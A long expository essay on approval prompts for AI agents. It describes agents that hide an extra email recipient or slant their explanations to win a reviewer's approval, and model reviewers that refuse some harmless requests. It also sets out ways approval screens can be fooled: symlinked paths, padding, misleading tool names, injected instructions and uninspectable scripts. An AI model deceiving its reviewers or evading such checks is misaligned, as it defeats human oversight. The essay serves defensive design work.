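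### Warnings and labels

Li and colleagues compared the notice at the start with two stronger warnings. One was a small reminder beside every response from the agent, and 20.0% of participants given it noticed something wrong. The other was an alert that appeared when the output was suspicious and made participants acknowledge it before continuing. Even with this alert, only 25.0% noticed something wrong, and 17.2% correctly identified the problem.

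The alert helped most when the problem was easy to verify. The rate of noticing rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert in a web search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. These figures are rough because probably only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, but the pattern fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the effort involved in checking. With a warning such as "Review this email carefully", the officer still has to find the problem, whereas "This address does not appear in your request" identifies what to check.

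Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the deception often reported trusting the agent more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A badge reading "Security check active" on an approval prompt could have the same effect, since the officer may assume the system has already checked the recipients.

Every task in Li and colleagues' study contained a deception, so they could not measure how many honest outputs the alert would have led people to doubt. This matters because a false alarm can lead a reviewer to refuse useful work. Frequent alerts could also add to approval fatigue.

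Labels that identify text as AI-generated have mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite studies in which such labels reduced trust, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite work that found labelled messages were no less persuasive. Both could be true, since people may say they trust a message less and still be persuaded by it. Marusich and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgment about when to rely on a language model. Other measures reduced overreliance but made decisions slower. The experiment used logic questions, so the disclaimer may work differently on someone trying to finish a task with an agent. So Weng's "untrusted" label gives the reviewer useful information but is weak protection by itself.

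### Training and feedback

Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated deceptions, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. Over 90% of participants who noticed a deception with either of the stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't test them again to see whether they were. Those who noticed a deception may also have been unusually careful already. Participants who had rated themselves as vigilant before the study were no better at noticing deceptions than those who hadn't, which is a reason to doubt self-reports about caution. Each session took about 40 minutes, which is a lot of time to spend if the training doesn't change behaviour.

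There is better evidence for feedback on real decisions. When Jones and colleagues told participants after each conversation whether their answer was correct, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Participants who got no feedback did not learn to trust the helpful assistant more. Reliance began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

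An organisation could apply this by later showing reviewers which of their approvals caused problems. But someone has to find out what happened after each approval, and it may take months to discover that a spreadsheet went to the wrong company. Because trust starts high, reviewers may also make their first bad approvals before they have learned anything. A simulation could give them quick feedback without real harm, although they might learn to recognise only the errors in the exercise.

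In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, explanations seemed to increase participants' reliance on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. The AI was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so its record gave little guidance about any particular prediction. Reviewers face the same difficulty with an agent that usually proposes sensible emails.

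### An argument against the action

A prompt could also show a reason to refuse, perhaps written by a second model told to look for problems. For the Keller email, it might read: "The request named only Maria Keller. This email also sends the expense file to another company." This would counter the selective reasons in the reassuring version, and the officer would not have to think of the objection.

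The evidence comes mainly from advice tasks in which a system gives reasons for an alternative to its own recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which these counter-explanations led to less overreliance than explanations that only supported the recommendation. It proposes showing them when a person's trust is high, to correct overreliance without causing an equal number of wrong rejections.

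In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, three groups of 50 people each judged 50 beer reviews with an AI's help. The first group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The second also saw highlighted words that supported the prediction, and the third saw highlighted words for the opposite judgment as well. Explanations made people rely more on wrong predictions, but the effect was weaker when they saw both sides. However, people who saw only the supporting words performed better overall than those who saw both. The researchers then tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. This seemed to shift people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

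These systems showed evidence for two answers to the same question, a simpler task than having two models argue about an agent's action. If a second model always has to object, it will produce weak objections to sound actions, and reviewers may refuse useful work or learn to ignore the objections. If it objects only when it finds a problem, reviewers may take its silence as approval. Both models may also have read the same misleading message.

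More argument could also make the decision worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy, so reviewers might side with the longer case regardless of its merits. A designer could reduce this risk by limiting each side to one short point linked to something the reviewer can check, such as the CC line or the original request.

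## Building the prompt from the action's parameters

A reviewer can quickly check a specific fact shown on the screen, such as an address on the CC line. To make sure such facts appear, a designer can have ordinary software outside the model's control copy them from the tool call. This software is called a trusted renderer. The agent can still give its reasons, but it no longer chooses which facts the reviewer sees.

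Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway, a separate program between an agent and its tools, that turns each risky tool call into a card on the user's phone. Most of the steps below follow their design, which *Approve What, Exactly?* describes in detail.

### From the tool call to the finished prompt

The harness first intercepts the tool call, so that the renderer works from the same function name and arguments that would be executed. Some platforms support this directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a confirmation feature that pauses an agent and returns the function name and parameter values to the developer's application, which shows them to the user. Browser agents are harder to handle because the action may be only a button click. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the recipient,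 amount, file and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It doesn't rely on the button's label, because whoever wrote the page chose it.

The harness then checks the call against a schema, which lists the arguments a tool accepts and their types. Kodathala and colleagues use closed schemas, so their gateway rejects any call with an argument that isn't on the list. A more lenient harness might pass an unknown argument to the tool without displaying it. For example, if the email schema had no entry for blind copies but the mail server accepted them, a blind copy could go out without appearing in the prompt.

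Next, the gateway puts the arguments in canonical form, with one standard spelling for each value. It converts email addresses to lower case, writes file paths out in full and splits shell commands into their separate parts. The attachment q3_expenses.xlsx might become /home/finance/reports/q3_expenses.xlsx, which distinguishes it from a file of the same name in another folder. The result is a descriptor Δ = Canon(*q*), where *q* is the original call. The descriptor contains the tool, the arguments and every target of the action, but never the agent's explanation. The gateway builds the card from Δ and later executes Δ, so the path it uses must match the one on the card.

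A fixed template turns the descriptor into readable text. For each tool, a developer writes a sentence with gaps, and code fills in the values. In an example from CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide for developers of agent interfaces, the email tool's own code generates "Send an email to" followed by the recipient argument. The mail software receives the same value. The sample tool accepts only one recipient, so the sentence is complete. If a developer added a CC argument without updating the template, the sentence would omit the second recipient, just as the agent's description did.

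Kodathala and colleagues list every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call in the title of their approval card. They also run an automated test to check that different descriptors produce different cards. A template that left out an email's CC line would fail this test, because two emails that differed only in that line would produce the same card.

The values can also mislead reviewers, since the model or an outsider may have written them. The gateway puts text in quotation marks and makes invisible characters visible. It also shortens long values, adding a warning and a button to expand them.

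The template starts with the fields that matter most to the decision. For an email, these are probably the recipients and attachments, followed by the subject and message. Because the order is fixed, the agent can't leave an awkward fact until last, as it did in the reassuring version of the Keller email.

The renderer then marks unusual values. Kodathala and colleagues check whether each recipient is new to the user, while Irshad and colleagues trace whether a value came from the user's instruction or from a web page. Tracing values with a simple search of the request would mark both recipients as unfamiliar, because the finance officer named Maria Keller but never typed her address. The harness could avoid this by looking up her name in the officer's contacts. It could also list marked recipients first.

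Finally, the renderer places the agent's explanation in a separate box, which stays closed until the officer opens it. The label identifies the text as the agent's own. The Keller request could then look like this:

```
Send an email to p.lindqvist@otherfirm.example
and m.keller@auditor.example?

Cc           p.lindqvist@otherfirm.example
             ! Not in your request
             ! You have never written to this address
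To           m.keller@auditor.example
             In your contacts as Maria Keller
Attachment   /home/finance/reports/q3_expenses.xlsx
Subject      "Q3 expense summary"
Message      "Dear Maria, please find the Q3 summary attached."

[+] The agent's explanation (written by AI, not checked)

[ Don't send ]   [ Send ]
```

The officer no longer depends on the agent to mention Lindqvist. The agent can still write a slanted explanation or a misleading subject line, but the prompt would now omit a recipient only if the schema, template or renderer had a fault.

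The card by Irshad and colleagues defaults to refusal. Cloudscape similarly advises against preselecting approval for risky actions, because a stray press of Enter could confirm one. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the reviewer's decision time.

### The four conditions of consent integrity

Weng defines consent integrity through four conditions. Let *A* be the action and *R*(*A*) the description of it that the person sees.

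1. Truthful rendering: trusted software computes *R*(*A*) from *A* itself and not from the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: *R*(*A*) includes the facts about *A* that matter for security, even if the action's code obscures them.
3. Trusted path: the person sees *R*(*A*) and answers through a channel that the agent cannot write to, cover up or answer by itself.
4. Binding: no different action *A′* can run under the person's consent to *R*(*A*).

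A prompt can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If trusted software builds a card from the Keller call but shows only the "to" address, the rendering is truthful but not faithful. If the officer replies in a chat window where the agent could also type "yes", there is no trusted path. Binding fails if the harness applies the officer's approval to a version of the email with a third recipient.

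The second condition requires someone to decide which facts matter. Weng wrote the definition for coding agents and lists facts such as network destinations, access to credentials, irreversible deletion and files written outside the workspace. An email tool needs a different list. Recipients obviously belong on it, but whoever writes the list could easily forget the reply-to address.

Kodathala and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that two different actions never produce the same card (*R*(Δ₁) = *R*(Δ₂) only if Δ₁ = Δ₂), the rule behind their automated test. This ensures that no argument is left off the card, though the officer may still miss one at the bottom of a long card. A designer could use this rule to make the card complete and a list like Weng's to decide what goes at the top.

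Weng also recognises that no software can determine the effects of every action, and so offers a weaker definition that a real system could meet. The prompt must show every relevant fact that the analysing software can reliably extract, and must apply the label "uninspectable" or "high-risk" to anything the software can't classify. The system may report that it can't classify an action, but it must not present that action as safe. Neither definition requires the person to understand what they read.

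### Precedents in signatures, payments and wallets

Weng adapted these conditions from a principle of digital signatures called "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the signer's screen to match the data the signature covers. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to break that match, and Weng cites work from 2002 on the problem.

Newer signing technology doesn't remove the problem. Kodathala and colleagues use a passkey, a credential stored on the user's phone, to sign a short code computed from the exact action. But the passkey system doesn't display what it signs, so the user has to rely on the approval page. The signature is evidence of informed approval only if that page is accurate.

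European payment rules apply the same principle to the amount and payee of a remote payment. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, cited by Kodathala and colleagues, the payer must see both, and the authentication code must be linked to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. This is known as dynamic linking.

An amount and a payee usually identify a payment, but reviewers need more details to check other actions. When Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only those two facts, attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a full card. The short card couldn't show an extra email recipient or an altered message. The reviewer was a program that missed differences at rates the researchers assumed, so the exact figures mean little.

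Weng explains that the trusted screen of a cryptocurrency hardware wallet gets its payment details directly from a protected chip. Weng adds that a person can understand the transaction data after light decoding. That is true of a simple transfer, but an instruction to a program on a blockchain can be as hard to read as a shell command. Agents often propose actions that are this hard to read.

Signed purchase mandates for shopping agents are a closer precedent. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with three signed records: an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate for the payment. The newer specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. Users who won't be present for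 the purchase can sign "open" versions that set limits in advance.

In AP2, when the user is present, the merchant first signs the checkout. The shopping agent then passes the mandates to a "trusted surface", which displays them and obtains the user's signature. The trusted surface must use deterministic code, and AP2 prohibits processing by a language model there. The checkout mandate includes a hash of the merchant's checkout, which is a short code that changes if any detail does. The merchant checks the hash before completing the sale. The agent might still choose the wrong item, but it shouldn't be able to show the user a lower price than the merchant will charge.

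The Keller email has no equivalent of the merchant. Only the agent has proposed the email's recipients, so the harness has no independently signed record to compare with the call. The call is good evidence of what the agent will send but weak evidence of what the officer wanted. Mandates have a similar limitation. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Aviv and colleagues argue that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

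AP2 is still changing. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops authentication standards, announced work on specifications for purchases by agents, with AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes that work as ongoing. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), *AP2 Mandates* makes mandates an optional extension that applies only if both the business and the shopping platform support it.

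### When the model or a supplier fills in the fields

The model may have written every field in an approval prompt, even if the labelled fields make it look as though software filled them in. CopilotKit documents both kinds of prompt. In the email example above, the tool's own code builds the request from its arguments. In the other kind, the model calls a separate tool that only asks for approval, and the model itself supplies the summary, the tool name and the "arguments".

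Both arrangements use the same card, so a reviewer can't tell them apart. In the second, the card shows only the model's copy of the arguments. If the model left out the CC line when it filled in the form, the officer would see one recipient, but the email could still go to two.

The model also fills in a field called "verdict", and the sample card automatically approves the request if that field contains "allow". CopilotKit tells developers to check their policy on the server first and to show the exact arguments. Those precautions are essential because the form's structure doesn't enforce them. A prompt is trustworthy only if the card reads the same data that the harness will execute.

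Even then, some of the words on the card may come from an untrusted provider, because a tool's provider chooses its name and schema. A provider could name a tool "save_draft" when it actually sends messages, and a trusted renderer would copy that name accurately. Of the permission systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, three explicitly trust third-party tool providers, while at least five treat them as possible adversaries.

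Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, assume that an attacker may control the tool descriptions a model reads. Their gateway gets its facts about each tool from a separate registry that the operator controls. An operator could keep display names and templates there too, so that the officer sees "Send a message" instead of the supplier's label. But someone has to examine the tool before writing its registry entry, and the supplier may change the tool later. Zhu and Wang's guarantees don't cover malicious code inside an authorised tool.

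They also check parts of the agent's explanation. The model must state the operation, the resources, the destination and any limits in fixed fields, and the gateway compares these with the call and with what the user authorised. For a numerical limit *b*, the rule is:

*b*(call) ≤ *b*(explanation) ≤ *b*(authorisation)

If an agent claims that it will export at most 100 records but requests 500 in its call, the gateway blocks the call. Free text in the explanation never gives an action more authority. In 136 test scenarios, the gateway always produced the specified result and allowed none of the 96 cases with serious contradictions. Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so the results show that the gateway follows its rules but not how well those rules suit real work.

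### Tests with simulated reviewers

Kodathala and colleagues compared their trusted card with a card whose text the agent wrote. They used programs and language models as reviewers instead of human participants.

In a test on 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, agents claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting a malicious action. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the approval prompt showed the agent's text and in 3% when it showed the trusted card. The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval.

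The program acting as reviewer compared the whole card with what the task required, which few people would do. The researchers also simulated a reviewer who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The trusted card did not protect this reviewer, and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5%.

Fifteen current language models then judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. In one attack, which resembled the Keller email, an agent secretly copied an outsider on a report for the user's boss. All 15 models approved it when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. The explanation seemed to have little influence on them, since removing it from the card changed at most 2 of 34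 decisions for any model.

The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the agent's description, but refused 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real message content. The models gave this as the reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. Fuller prompts can still lead reviewers to refuse some legitimate actions, because each extra detail gives them something else to object to.

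Irshad and colleagues tested their browser card in 24 scenarios with several language models operating the browser. Attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card caused no false blocks. A program again made the approval decisions.

These results establish that a trusted renderer can display the decisive facts. Reviewers seem to benefit from those facts much less reliably. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact arguments reduced unsafe approvals only modestly, and many of the unsafe proposals looked harmless unless the reviewer also knew about earlier steps.

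### Choosing a layout

A designer can show the raw parameters, fill a template with them, have a second model summarise them, or combine these methods.

| Layout | Readability | New tools | Upkeep | Remaining room for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw parameters | Poor for most people, especially with long values | Works immediately | Very little | Misleading names and values, or key facts buried among minor ones |
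| Template | Good | Needs a template first | One template per tool, updated when the tool changes | Misleading values, or facts the template omits |
| Second model | Usually good | Works immediately | New tests when the model changes | Omissions, errors and instructions hidden in values |
| Mixed layout | Good, but takes up more space | Falls back to raw parameters | Templates for the most important tools | Misleading values, or an explanation the reviewer trusts too much |

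Raw parameters are a sensible fallback because showing them doesn't depend on anyone anticipating the tool, but they still need to be displayed carefully. In an audit of ten frameworks for running agents, Kodathala and colleagues found that only OpenClaw came with a card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of values. The other frameworks leave this to each developer.

Templates suit an organisation with a stable set of tools, such as email, invoice payment and calendar editing, because it can write and test the templates in advance. If users can connect any tool they like, the organisation won't have a template for each one.

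Having a second model write the description avoids that upkeep. The model would receive only the tool name and parameters, without the emails and web pages that the agent has read. For the Keller call, it might write, "Sends the Q3 expense spreadsheet to two people at different companies." Because it doesn't receive the agent's reasons, it can't repeat them. But the agent may have copied outside text into the message or subject line, so a planted instruction could still reach the second model. The second model could also leave out a recipient by mistake.

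No study appears to have tested this arrangement with human reviewers. Language models performed well on trusted cards, which suggests that they can pick out important facts, but they were approving or refusing actions, not writing summaries for someone else. Hossain and colleagues warn that any summary of consequences is one more thing the reviewer has to trust, and that a confident error in it could mislead them.

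Existing guidance suggests a limited role for a second model. AWS recommends using deterministic rules to decide how risky an action is, with a language model's judgment only as an optional input that the rules check again. The harness could treat summaries the same way, confirming that every address in the call also appears in the summary and showing the template or raw parameters if any address is missing. This check would catch a missing recipient but not a misleading verb. For purchases under AP2, a model-written summary couldn't appear on the trusted surface.

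A mixed layout shows a short sentence and the most important fields first, with the complete call and the agent's explanation available below. In Cloudscape's version for ordinary tool calls, the dialog keeps the arguments in an expandable section. For a one-time action such as a software release, Cloudscape shows the service, version and location as labelled fields, along with the release's effect and the time limit for reversing it.

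The second version is better for consequential actions because the reviewer can see the main facts without opening anything. An expandable section is a good place for the agent's explanation or a long technical identifier, but the recipient, in this case Lindqvist's address, should always be visible to the officer.

For a tool without a template, the mixed layout can show the raw parameters and make clear that nobody has prepared a readable version. Similarly, if a tool has no schema, the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues always requires approval and flags the missing schema on the card.

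## When the parameters do not show what will happen

Even when a trusted renderer copies every argument of a tool call correctly, the reviewer may not be able to tell what the action will do. The argument may be a long text the model wrote, a name that leads to a different file, or a command whose effect depends on a script stored elsewhere. An agent that works by clicking on a screen may supply only the position of each click.

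### Text the model wrote

The body of the Keller email is a parameter, like the address, so a trusted renderer shows exactly the text Maria Keller will receive. But the model wrote that text and could have put any claim in it. Suppose the agent proposes a payment of £4,200 to a supplier, with the note "Approved by finance, second reminder". If the prompt labels this "Note" and shows it in the same font as the amount, the officer reviewing it could mistake it for an entry from the accounting system, even though nobody in finance has approved the payment.

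A designer can put the agent's explanation in a collapsed section, because it is only commentary. But the body of an email is part of what the officer is approving, and it might contain a confidential figure or a promise the company can't keep. The officer therefore needs to be able to read all of it and to know who wrote it. Besides using quotation marks, the prompt could label the text, for example "Message to Maria Keller, written by the agent". Plain text is safer than formatted text, because a message with its own headings and tick marks could look like part of the prompt.

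The text also needs a fixed space below the recipients and the amount, so that a long message can't push Lindqvist's address off the screen. Weng lists pushing details out of view among the known ways of forging an approval, and the proposed design strips padding from a command before displaying it. This is reasonable for a shell command, because extra blank space rarely changes its effect. But an email's recipient gets the blank lines too, so a prompt that silently dropped them would not match what the agent is about to send. The prompt could show a marker such as "[60 blank lines]" instead.

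Shortening a message can also hide important details. If the box shows only the first five lines of a 900-word email, a request to use a new bank account could be on the thirtieth. Software can search the whole message for links, sums of money and account numbers, and list them above the box. But it will miss a confidential fact expressed in ordinary words, so the officer still has to read an important email in full, which takes several minutes.

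### Names that stand for something else

A reviewer can tell from a file name where an action will happen only if the name leads where it appears to. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that looks like a file or folder but redirects any program that opens it to another location. Links have many ordinary uses, such as a link called "latest" that always leads to the newest set of reports.

Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin give the example of an agent that may work only inside the folder /repo and asks for exports/latest. That path is inside /repo, but it is a link to /private/payroll. A schema check would accept it because the check examines only the path's text, not its destination. Writing out the full path, /repo/exports/latest, is just as misleading. The slides' solution is to follow the link first, then reject the request if the destination is outside the permitted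 folder.

An approval prompt can use the same step to show the reviewer both names. If the attachment in the Keller email were a link, the card might look like this:

```
Attachment   /home/finance/reports/q3_expenses.xlsx
             ! Leads to /home/finance/payroll/salaries_2026.xlsx
```

The officer needs the first name to recognise the file they asked for and the second to see what the agent will really send.

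According to Anthropic's documentation, when a path goes through a link, Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the path it resolves to. A rule that allows access applies only if both paths match, while a rule that denies access applies if either does. The editing tools won't write to a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the real file. If a write passes through a linked folder and lands outside the working directories, any approval prompt for it names the resolved path. If the software can't resolve a path, for instance because the links form a loop, the file tools block the operation.

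Most people can't tell whose account a number belongs to, and a payee name beside it doesn't help if the model supplied both. The harness could look up the number in the company's supplier records and show the name listed there, or a warning if there is none. An email address such as finance-all@ may reach two hundred people, so the prompt could show the number of recipients. These lookups depend on accurate, current records. If a supplier has just changed banks, its new account would trigger the same warning as a fraudulent one, and the reviewer would have to phone someone to find out which it is.

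Resolving a name can also have side effects. As Anthropic explains, looking up a path on a network drive can contact the computer named in the path, and on Windows it can send that computer the user's credentials. Claude Code therefore normally asks before its file tools read from such a path, even if the user has already allowed the reading tool. Similarly, the harness may have to contact the server to find out where a shortened web address leads.

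### Whose duty it is to show the destination

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants could ask a user to approve an edit while showing the file's name but not its real destination. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings.

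Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Anthropic argued that the user had made two explicit decisions, first to trust the folder when starting the session and then to approve the edit. The company considered the user responsible for the outcome. But SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* reports that Anthropic said it had added mitigations before it heard from Wiz, and ITPro notes that current versions resolve links.

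Wiz argued that human approval works only if the reviewer receives accurate information. It advised vendors to resolve links before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project. It described the disagreement as an open design question about whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave them to judge it. In *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, the newsletter clinesec calls Anthropic's position coherent but also sees it as a reflex to pass responsibility to the user.

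That position has some merit. Users need to take care over what they open, because a project from an untrustworthy source can do harm in many ways once someone runs its code, and no approval prompt can expose them all. But neither of the user's two decisions covered the file that would change. The user made the first before the agent had proposed anything, and the second referred to a different file. Software can resolve a link almost instantly, while a user would have to leave the prompt and inspect the file by hand, with no reason to suspect that it was a link.

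The decision to trust a folder is also weaker evidence of consent than it appears. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reported that Anthropic and Microsoft had both declined reports of a separate problem, citing the prompt that asks whether to trust a folder. Gal Weizman, the researcher who wrote up that problem, replied that everyone presses "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

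Links have been treated differently when the user had refused access. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code read a file through a link even though the user had explicitly denied access to that file. The advisory lists this as a vulnerability, and users with automatic updates received a fix. In the case Wiz reported, the user had given approval, but only for the name shown on the screen.

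A company may feel less pressure to fix behaviour that it doesn't classify as a vulnerability. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reports a researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still hid the real destination in November, although Anthropic had improved the command-line version. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informational. If the claim is correct, a developer could see the true path in the command-line version and a misleading one in VS Code.

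Showing destinations creates work for reviewers. Developers often use links, so a rule that flags every write outside the project will interrupt some who set up those links themselves. Resolved paths are also longer and less familiar. On a Mac, for example, /etc resolves to /private/etc, and a reviewer who doesn't know this might refuse a harmless action.

### Commands and scripts

Anthropic's documentation illustrates Claude Code's approval prompt with the command `npm test`, described as "Run the test suite". The reviewer can see the whole command, but it runs whatever the project's settings define as its test, which could be a set of harmless checks or a script that deletes a database.

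Software has to look beyond the command to find out what will happen. Weng built a prototype analyser that does this in about 500 lines of Python. It begins by making the command readable: it removes padding, fills in variables where it can, and decodes any encoded parts, repeating the decoding if there are more layers.

The analyser then checks for the security-relevant facts on Weng's list. It reports a capability to the reviewer even when it can't establish every detail. For example, it might be able to report that a command runs code fetched from the network, but not what that code does.

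If the command runs a script, the analyser examines the script's contents in the same way. It clears the script only if everything in it stays within a limited set of operations. If the script starts other programs, uses the network or assembles new code as it runs, the analyser reports the dangers it can identify or labels the action "uninspectable". It also flags the command if it can't find the script.

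The analyser also tracks where files came from. It checks a script when the agent writes it and reuses the result when the agent runs it, which avoids a second prompt. If the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the prompt describes the action as running code from the network. When the agent builds a program on the user's computer, the analyser treats the build tool as safe, so it could miss something harmful in a third-party component that the tool downloads.

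Commands that raise none of these concerns run without a prompt. This is supposed to reduce approval fatigue, but it works only if the analyser recognises enough harmless commands.

### What the analyser flagged

Weng tested the analyser on two public collections that other people had compiled. The first, GTFOBins, is a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned it into 1,330 commands covering 478 programs. The second, tldr-pages, provided 28,798 examples of normal use from 6,503 tools. The analyser flagged 90.0% of the misuses and silently passed the rest, but it also prompted for 95.9% of the ordinary commands.

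The reasons for the prompts are as important as their number. The shares below follow from Weng's figures.

| What the reviewer would get | Catalogued misuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| A prompt for an "uninspectable" action | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

A named danger is informative because it was more than three times as common among the misuses as among the ordinary commands. The "uninspectable" label was more common among the ordinary commands, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about whether a command is harmful. Reviewers who see it on nearly every command will soon stop treating it as a warning.

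Most of these labels result from the analyser's list of trusted tools. A command can run without a prompt only if its tool is on the list, and 83.4% of the ordinary commands were uninspectable simply because their tool wasn't. Adding a tool removes the prompts for its normal uses, but it can also let some of its misuses through. All the misuses that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool.

Those 133 misuses varied in seriousness. Eighty-five wrote to temporary folders that the analyser doesn't treat as outside the project. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would become dangerous only if a later step used them, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 included ways of escaping from text editors and similar programs to do something else, which the analyser failed to recognise.

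Better analysis can improve the trade-off between missed misuses and needless prompts. An earlier version let 15.0% of the misuses through without a prompt. Weng reduced this to 10.0% by detecting more writes to sensitive locations and more credential reads, and by examining commands nested inside other commands. Weng still concludes that software that examines actions only at the point of approval can't escape this trade-off.

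The prompt rate for ordinary commands probably overstates the burden on a typical developer. The tldr collection has a few examples for each tool, so an obscure program counts about as much as one that developers use every hour. Someone who works mainly with thirty tools could add them to the list and see far fewer prompts. Some prompts are also justified, because the collection includes commands that erase files or whole disks.

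A designer can also trust particular uses of a tool instead of the entire tool. Anthropic's documentation lists commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and normally runs without approval, including `find`, which searches for files. But `find` can also delete files, so Claude Code requires approval when the command includes the option to delete. It also requires approval for commands that it can't fully parse or that are longer than 10,000 characters. This should let through more ordinary work at the same level of risk, but someone has to know the dangerous options of every tool on the list and keep up with new ones. The documentation also warns that rules restricting a command's arguments are fragile, because there are many ways to write the same command.

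### What the prototype leaves out

Weng's results cover only the part of the design that analyses actions. The design assumes that the agent can act only through the analyser and can't access the approval screen. Weng specifies both conditions but doesn't implement them. The prototype binds each approval to the exact action, but an agent with another way to access the computer would bypass both that check and the analysis. The analyser's average time of 0.056 milliseconds per command also excludes the unbuilt parts.

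Weng tested the analyser with a program that imitated a compromised agent by describing a harmless action while attempting something else. The tests included no commercial agent and no human reviewers. The analyser let none of the 22 malicious cases, which Weng had selected or written, through silently, and it raised no false alarms on 10 harmless tasks. Weng warns against relying on these results because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its author's own cases but missed common misuses of trusted tools.

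This leaves the question of what a reviewer should do with an uninspectable command. A finance officer can't read a script that the analyser couldn't classify, and refusing everything with that label would stop most work. One answer is to run the command in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a running program can use. Anthropic recommends sandboxing for limits that don't depend on the wording of a command. The prompt could then describe those limits:

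> Run tidy_reports.py? The contents of this script could not be checked. It can change files only in /home/finance/reports and cannot use the network.

The officer still doesn't know what the script will do but can judge the worst outcome, which is the loss of the reports folder. However, legitimate scripts will fail if they need something outside the limits, and someone must then decide whether to relax those limits.

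Developers can avoid some of these commands by giving the agent narrower tools. A tool called "delete_folder" with one argument for the path is much easier to describe than a script that happens to delete a folder. Each tool takes time to build, and the agent can do less with a fixed set of them than with a general command line.

### Agents that click on screens

Some agents operate websites and desktop programs by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Their tool calls can contain nothing more than an action and its coordinates, such as `click(x=812, y=604)`. A renderer can add a screenshot with the button marked, but the effect of pressing "Continue" depends on the rest of the page, including boxes that the agent never touched.

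In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how agents and people respond to manipulative interfaces. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. They first tested six agents without supervision. Four used general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with browser-control software. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, were commercial agents built for this kind of work.

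All six agents avoided some forms of pressure, such as false claims of popularity. All four general-purpose models failed when a site had selected a harmful option in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noticed a box for sharing information and left it alone because it was already ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed that a site had added a duplicate item to the shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. Newer models may be more careful, but an approval prompt based on the agent's own clicks would still omit the consent to share information, because the agent never clicked the box.

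Tang and colleagues then asked 22 people to complete eight of the tasks themselves and to oversee Operator on the other eight. The participants watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

In the paper's table of results, people overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four where everyone avoided it, and less often in two. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that oversight reduced susceptibility in 14 tasks.

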